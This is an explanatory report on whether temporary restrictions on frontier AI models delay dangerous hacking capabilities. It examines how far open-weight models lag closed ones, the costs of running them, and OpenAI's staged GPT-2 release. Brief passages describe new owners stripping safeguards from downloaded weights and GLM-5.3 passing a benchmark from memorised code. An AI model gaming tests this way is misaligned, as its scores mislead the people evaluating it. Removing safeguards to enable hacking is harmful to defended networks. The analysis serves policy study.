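# Do temporary restrictions on frontier AI capabilities buy useful time?

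## What is restricted, and what is the delay supposed to achieve?

A temporary restriction on a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models at a given date) temporarily prevents some people from using some of its capabilities. Developers usually impose these restrictions, though governments began to do so as well in 2026. They nearly always do so because a useful capability is also dangerous. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for intruders. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2019 when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, and by late 2026 several of the largest American and Chinese developers had restrictions in place. Cheap models that anyone can download tend to reach comparable capability within months. A restriction therefore gains some time, and its value depends on how long that time lasts and what people do with it.

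### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A language model is a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. There are often hundreds of billions of them. Whoever holds the file can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to behave differently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a hostile holder could remove the model's safeguards and make it better at harmful tasks. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the file online for anyone to download. The developer cannot then recall the file or see what people do with their copies.

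Under hosted access, the model file stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests through a website or an API, a connection that lets other programs use the model. The developer can then train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of those who abuse the service. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but several together let little through.

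When a model's weights leave the server, filters and account checks stay behind. Refusal training goes with the weights, but a new owner can remove it with further training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its downloadable models, based a release policy on this difference in December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing them, it plans to test the model with the service's protections switched off, which is closer to how a stranger would run it.

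### The forms a restriction takes

Five arrangements recur, and developers often combine them.

- A developer can withhold the weights and let people use the model only as a service. Alibaba introduced the latest edition of Qwen, one of the world's most downloaded open-weight families, without its weights, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.
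- Gated access limits hosted use to approved users or purposes. OpenAI prepared a broad release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but kept its strongest hacking capabilities for a limited group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.
- In a staged release, access widens step by step, from few users to many or from weaker versions to stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, in June 2026, to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, with wider availability promised "in the coming weeks", according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.
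- A defender-first release gives selected defenders the model before other people can use it. The best-known case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which opened Claude Mythos Preview to chosen technology partners so that they could get ahead of its offensive potential, in the account of CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication.
- A postponed launch keeps the whole public waiting. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 provides for such a wait: as O'Brien describes it, the government may vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, with developers taking part voluntarily.

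Open-weight developers can also help defenders before they release a model. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese company Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models before release. Unlike a temporary restriction, this changes the model the public receives rather than the release date.

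Besides protecting defenders, a delay can give the developer time to find out what it has built. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but acknowledged that unforeseen risks could arise, especially if users combined the model with other tools. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) quotes the company giving "that uncertainty" as a reason for its phased release. A few weeks of supervised use may resolve that kind of uncertainty. Securing a country's hospitals and power companies takes longer, so a delay that is long enough for the developer can be far too short for them.

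### Why restrictions run out

Sometimes the developer itself soon lifts the restriction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI put models with comparable hacking capabilities on open sale two weeks after limiting its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams. Anthropic, by contrast, still had not put Mythos Preview on general release that month, seven months after announcing it. But even a restriction that a developer never lifts stops being effective once someone else publishes a model with the same capabilities, which falling costs make likely.

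The cost of training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use these figures to introduce the two causes of the decline: chips deliver more computation per dollar, and better methods need less computation for the same result.

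The rate is much less certain for today's language models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, Anson Ho estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold each year. His 80 percent interval is twofold to fiftyfold, and the error bars on the published estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

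That range makes a large practical difference. Suppose a capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, which is roughly the top of what GPT-4 reportedly cost. If chip prices stay the same, a tenfold annual decline cuts the cost to $1 million after two years, which a small company could afford. A twofold annual decline leaves it at $25 million, while a fiftyfold decline cuts it to $40,000, which a determined individual could pay.

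Ho gives reasons to distrust any single number. Researchers often do not know how much computation was used to train a model, and developers may tune their models to the tests that measure capability. Some of the gain also seems to come from methods that help mainly in large training runs. In one experiment he discusses, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of the progress is of this kind, developers with little computing power benefit less than the headline rate implies. Better data and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one), by contrast, help these developers. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computation.

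Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and the computation used to train frontier language models 5-fold a year. The leading developers spend more because each new level of capability costs more to reach first, while others can wait for existing levels to become cheaper.

Pilz, Heim and Brown put both movements into one small model. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of computation, and that computation produces a performance *p*:

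p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is how much computation hardware delivers per dollar, and f_a is how efficiently algorithms turn computation into performance. Both improve with time. As they do, the investment needed to reach a given performance *p* falls, so more actors can reach it. This is called the access effect. The performance attainable with a fixed investment *i* also rises, which is called the performance effect. Large investors use it to reach levels that nobody has reached before.

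They then follow a hypothetical "Capability X", which the largest developers reach first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By then the largest developers have more capable models. This advantage may help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before users of weaker models exploit them. It shrinks where extra capability no longer improves performance. It may also help little in biology, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

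The simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares the same efficiency gains, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Rising budgets and secret methods let the leaders pull further ahead. Publishing a model's weights narrows the gap, because it immediately and irreversibly gives the capability to people who could not have paid for the training.

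How much a restriction achieves depends on what it is compared with. Compared with publishing the weights on the first day, withholding them preserves all the time until somebody else catches up. Compared with selling hosted access to everyone under good safeguards, limiting access to approved customers stops only the misusers who would have evaded those safeguards, and it also excludes all the legitimate customers who were not approved.

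### Nonproliferation or an adaptation buffer

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to treat dangerous AI capabilities somewhat as they treat nuclear materials. They argue that rival states can deter one another, but terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can do. They propose three measures. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means guarding the weights of dangerous models well enough to keep out well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, though they consider protection against a superpower's spies implausible. AI security means putting safeguards on models the public can use. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

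The policy researcher Helen Toner responded to them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She grants most of their premises, agreeing that AI may make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that society is not ready, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she does not accept that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage this risk.

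Toner's argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target moves with the best models. A government that wants to know how fast the field is advancing can watch the few organisations able to build the largest systems. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage, and more people can reach it as the cost falls. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less.

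She asks the reader to imagine that nuclear engineers kept finding ways to build a bomb from less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would intrude further on people's lives every year while preventing a smaller share of the danger. She therefore rejects indefinite nonproliferation as ineffective and damaging to freedom. But she also criticizes supporters of open models who do no more than reject it, since the dangerous capability will still arrive.

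Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Much of the preparation she has in mind needs no AI, such as helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches and notes that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

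Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability through limited, targeted measures. She approves of developers keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to start the buffer earlier through better forecasting. The usual window opens when a model first demonstrates a capability, but Toner's buffer can start as soon as the capability is clearly forecast. She thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

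She is far from sure that this will be enough. If progress is very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and possibly a loss of control over AI systems, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances in that case. Defences might not be ready in time even for a single threat, because the buffer could be too short, the necessary changes could be too hard, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of coping with machines more capable than people.

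Toner's position is closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but in the expert version of their paper they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and value it because it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. They still disagree about how much control the delay justifies. Hendrycks and colleagues would license and track high-end chips much as governments track enriched uranium, citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computation behind a model and its test performance. That correlation is a good reason to think chip controls can slow whoever wants the best model, but a much weaker reason to think they can hold back a fixed capability, because the computation needed for it keeps falling. Toner accepts chip controls for the frontier and considers them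 useless against someone with eight processors in a basement.

### What has to be true for a restriction to be worthwhile

Both positions, read this way, depend on the interval doing some good. For a given restriction, that requires four claims to hold together.

1. The restriction delays the actors who matter. It fails here if an attacker already has a substitute, meaning another model or route that serves well enough. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, raised this objection in June 2026, when Anthropic had taken its Fable 5 model offline to comply with a government order. The Winnipeg Free Press reports that he had reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also carry.
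2. Defenders act in the interval. They have to learn about the coming capability, obtain whatever tools they need and have the staff to use them. A gate that admits a few large companies does little for a small water utility unless those companies' work reaches it.
3. What they do lasts. A repaired flaw stays repaired, but the next model may find ten others, and a defence that works only against today's attacks leaves people where they started once the window closes.
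4. The gain exceeds the cost. Researchers and businesses lose the use of the model for as long as the restriction runs, and so do the defenders whom nobody thought to admit. A government that approves customers also acquires a power it may be slow to give up. OpenAI complied in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol but, as O'Brien reports, objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

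## How soon do comparable capabilities appear in cheap open models?

After a developer first demonstrates a dangerous capability, three later dates matter: when, if ever, a rival company matches it in a closed model (one that runs only on its owner's servers), when an open-weight model matches it, and when such an open-weight model becomes cheap enough for ordinary users. A rival's closed model weakens the original restriction only to the extent that the rival is more lenient about whom it serves and which requests it allows.

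Most published estimates measure the lag of open-weight models, and they range from three to ten months. Some of that spread reflects real change in the lag over time, but much of it comes from differences in the tests used and in the criteria for catching up.

### How researchers compute a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to choose a threshold score on a test and count the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's o1-preview passed a threshold in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 followed 4.3 months later. This method tends to overstate the lag a little. The first model to pass a threshold has often scored high partly by chance, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so there are more chances for a closed model to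 do this.

Nobody could have known until January 2025 that open models were 4.3 months behind on that test, but a developer deciding whether to withhold o1-preview would have needed the figure in September 2024. A past lag predicts the next one only if the pace stays the same.

Epoch AI combines the scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day *d* from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available. They looked for *t*, the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag on that day is

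lag(d) = d − t

and the average over the period was four months. Their earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave three.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled test scores and generously counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

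Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how the two rules can differ. It scored 151.6 on the index, against 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap widely (about 148 to 159 and 151 to 161), so the models may count as level under the generous rule, which would give a shorter lag.

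Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so using that pair to convert points into months would give about twice the headline figure.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The index also omits models without enough public test results, and leading companies do not always release their best models. A restricted model can therefore be missing from the frontier Epoch uses to measure the lag.

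The gap between the release dates of closed models and comparable open ones may be shorter than the gap between what their developers have in the laboratory. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimates in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Chinese developers can use those months to keep improving their scores. The gap between release dates is still more useful for judging a restriction, because attackers can use only released models.

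### The lag in hacking ability

The lag in the specific ability that a restriction targets can be longer or shorter than the lag on a general index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

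The comparison covers two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding weaknesses in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

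The other kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

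The same open model is four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long attack. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. An attacker who relies on the model for the whole attack needs it to have the skills and keep track of the plan, while one who can do the planning may need it only for the short tasks.

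AISI lists other limits. It did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimates their capabilities slightly. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than a well-defended network. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how far open models trail in other fields, such as biology.

How far open models lag depends on the capability measured. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but its overall ability was similar only to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Lyptus Research rates hacking tasks by how long they take a human and measures how long a task models can manage. It estimates that open models are about 5.7 months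 behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that models can manage has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as the leading closed models can.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, had the opposite profile to GLM-5.2, with strong general scores and weaker hacking results. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly just before its weights were due to be released, and its safeguards did not impede the testing. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

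The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Models receive a description of a flaw and earn points for each stage they reach towards a working exploit, a way of using the flaw to make a program do something unauthorised. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent and reached the final, most serious stage on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

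The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US government science adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would learn a lot about programming but little about exploiting vulnerabilities. If this is correct, safeguards on closed models also slow the copying of the abilities they guard. But this only slows developers who copy, and Z.ai's next model showed that such abilities can be developed without copying.

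### Recognising a flaw, finding one and exploiting it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected defenders. Sceptics soon argued that the company had exaggerated. Some said small, freely available models could already do what Mythos Preview did. If so, the restriction could have bought hardly any time. But they were mixing up three tasks of very different difficulty.

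Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already singled out is one ability. Searching a large program unaided and finding an unknown flaw, without raising too many false alarms, is another. A third is turning a known flaw into a working exploit. An attacker who starts from nothing has to both find a flaw and exploit it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. These models only had to recognise flaws that Mythos Preview had already found and Anthropic had published, so the hardest part of the search was over. A fair test of unaided search would also include large amounts of sound code and count the small model's false alarms.

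AISLE made a stronger claim in June, saying its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Chinese security company 360 made a similar claim that month for a system that combined AI models with security data and automated tools. Specialists built both systems, and both firms had a commercial interest in their claims. If the claims are correct, a skilled team can make up for a weaker model with good tools, but a novice who downloads a model cannot count on doing the same.

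Evidence about unaided search partly supports the sceptics. Epoch AI found no benchmark for unaided search that still separated the best models. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them too. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and better judged how serious a flaw was. Those improvements save human checkers a lot of work, so they may still matter in practice.

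By November 2026, cheap open models matched several closed ones at investigating leads to security flaws, a task between recognizing a flaw and searching for one. The Israeli firm A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each and gave each model the same 100 leads to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 percent per run, and only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over three runs. The comparison covered models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so it doesn't directly compare the open models with Mythos.

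The new applications in that test avoid a problem that affects many other tests. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular's researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed. Irregular had seen closed models do this as well, so the problem does not invalidate every comparison between open and closed models. But high scores on well-known code are a less reliable guide to how a model would do on a company's private software.

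The sceptics' case is weakest for building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on whether small models can recognise flaws is not relevant to this advance.

### Who matched Mythos Preview, and when

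The first apparent match came within sixteen days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Early comparisons put it roughly level with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced this partly to a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, while the defenders admitted in April received a much stronger version. Good models also scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so differences between them no longer showed. On newer, harder tests, the April version was clearly better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, compared with about seven for Mythos Preview.

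OpenAI took about eleven weeks to overtake Anthropic. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly stronger than Mythos Preview and also available only to vetted organisations. By 23 June, Axios reported, a more permissive version of OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. This ended Anthropic's sole lead but did not by itself make the capability available to everyone.

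The strongest open-weight candidate is GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. That puts the weights' release in late August, about four and a half months after Anthropic's announcement. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

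The test results only partly agree with them. Z.ai published its own scores with the announcement, and The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's tests.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | Source of the scores |
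|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw from a description | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai, in The Standard |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai, in The Standard |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai, in The Standard |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic, in Kumari |
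| CyScenarioBench: multistage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios completed at least once | Mythos Preview: 29.2% of runs completed | Irregular, in Pogorelec; Anthropic, in Epoch AI |

The tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI considers that benchmark essentially saturated. On the harder exploit tests, GLM-5.3 scores well below Mythos 5 by Z.ai's own figures. The 78 percent that Z.ai reports for Mythos 5 is close to the 76 percent that the British and American institutes measured for the leading American models, so Z.ai does not seem to have understated its rival's score.

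Anthropic's result is the best evidence that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts is too small to separate the two models. But Mythos Preview completed an exploit in only 14 percent of its attempts in that test, while the leading American models did so on about half the flaws in the institutes' July test. Mythos 5 is only modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, so model improvements between April and July probably don't explain the whole gap. The two tests may have been run under different conditions, and another set-up might show a clearer difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

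Irregular's result suggests that a gap remains. If GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen scenarios at least once and never completed the other ten, its success rate per run was at most 23 percent, even if it succeeded every time on those three, while Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its runs. This comparison assumes that Irregular tested both models on the same scenarios, which the published figures do not establish. Irregular nevertheless called GLM-5.3's result the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model.

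*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, reaches a lower estimate from a wider set of tests. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, released in August, matches the scores that closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier, in January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was publicly known. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but this ranking does not establish whether the model had reached Mythos's level.

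On the evidence up to December 2026, an open model came close to Mythos Preview on at least one demanding exploit test in under five months, but did not match it on every task. Attackers who needed only the ability tested could benefit immediately, while those who needed reliable, complete attacks on whole networks still had a weaker tool.

### What people had expected

Anthropic's stated expectation did not include a date. In September, Fasano and colleagues recalled that the pace of progress had suggested the ability would "eventually proliferate" to many other models. In June, the founder of Z.ai was more specific, telling Elon Musk that open-weight models would reach the level of Claude Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. *GLM-5.2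 is the new best open model*, a LessWrong post from the same month, quotes Håvard Ihle, who reports results on the WeirdML benchmark. He said GLM-5.2 had moved him towards expecting a Chinese model at the Mythos level in less than a year, though he was "still very unsure".

The measured lags give two more rough forecasts. Adding AISI's four to seven months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its tests could not show whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. A more cautious forecast accounts for the jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, the trend would reach its level in November 2026, and open models trailing the trend by four to seven months would reach it between March and June 2027.

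GLM-5.3 came at the early end of the first range. If Anthropic's exploit test counts as a match, even a cautious forecast made in spring would have put the date more than half a year too late. By Barry's index, however, the cautious dates were still possible at the end of 2026.

The speed of Z.ai's improvement favours the shorter forecasts. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier. Z.ai says it changed only the later stage of training, where it used more varied practice tasks and more computation. Z.ai reported a score of 54 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, up from the 24 percent that the official testers found for GLM-5.2. Interconnects argues that copying a rival's outputs cannot explain most of this gain, because a developer still has to build the practice environments and the systems to run them at scale. A company that can build these does not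 need access to the restricted model.

Lambert also thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals, because Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses while OpenAI and Anthropic serve many kinds of customer. That gives general buyers a reason to discount the model's scores, but it doesn't reassure defenders if hacking is one of the uses Z.ai has concentrated on.

### What it costs to run an open model

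Open models are free to download but cost money to run. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to calculate that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI rented the open models from other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

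DeepSeek's run was the cheapest but also made the least progress through the simulated network, so its price doesn't show that the cost barrier has collapsed. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten tries, or about ten runs per success, while the best closed model needed fewer than two. On a real network, the nine failures could also alert the defenders.

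Better open models can cost more than the ones they replace. On a general set of work tasks, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a cost of $0.68 per task for GLM-5.3, up from $0.44 for GLM-5.2 but well below the $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. In A Security's November test, GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 for each confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest closed model and $0.81 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures cover only part of the system, so a full scan would cost more.

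Smaller versions cost even less to use. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and it produced a working exploit for $20.40, after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. The model did not have to find the flaws, and the human was a security researcher. Even so, an individual could have afforded to repeat the experiment.

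Hardware is a larger obstacle for people who want to run the best models privately. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights. The hosting company Doubleword serves it in a compact format that uses one byte per weight (*GLM 5.3*), so the weights alone need about 750 gigabytes of memory. A home computer's graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes. Kimi K3 is about three times as large as GLM-5.3.

Most individuals will therefore rent, and several American companies offer open models by the hour or by the amount of text processed. Renters don't have to buy the machines, but the company they rent from can watch for abuse and close their accounts. Criminals who can afford their own server escape that oversight at once, while people with a single computer have to wait until a smaller model has the same capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models for consumer hardware trailed the frontier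 by a year or less. At that pace, such a model would match Mythos Preview by about April 2027, or later if Mythos Preview is so far ahead of the trend that smaller models take longer to catch up.

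## What did the staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with a small version and ending with the full model. The release is an early and unusually well-documented case of a developer delaying a language model for fear of misuse. Outsiders reproduced the model, OpenAI lifted the restriction, and people could then look for the harm the company had feared.

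### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI feared

The full model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening line, it could continue in a matching style for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), says that about half of its attempts were reasonable on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water. It scored 63 percent on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The previous record was 59 percent, and people score above 95.

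OpenAI feared that others would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. People could already do all of this by hand, so the worry was mainly that the model would make it cheaper. OpenAI had also found that, with extra training on Amazon reviews, the model could write reviews with a chosen star rating and product category, which would be useful to sellers of fake reviews.

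OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller model, and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. Its stated aim was only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey published two years later, says that OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

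Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the next day that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. Others defended the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

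### Four steps in nine months

In February OpenAI withheld the model and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It adopted a policy of staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Share of full size | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
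| February | 124 million | 8% | Lets researchers experiment while the full model stays private |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less risky than the full model; many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | 50% | No malicious use found so far; several useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Little more convincing than the previous version; no strong evidence of misuse; helps research on detection |

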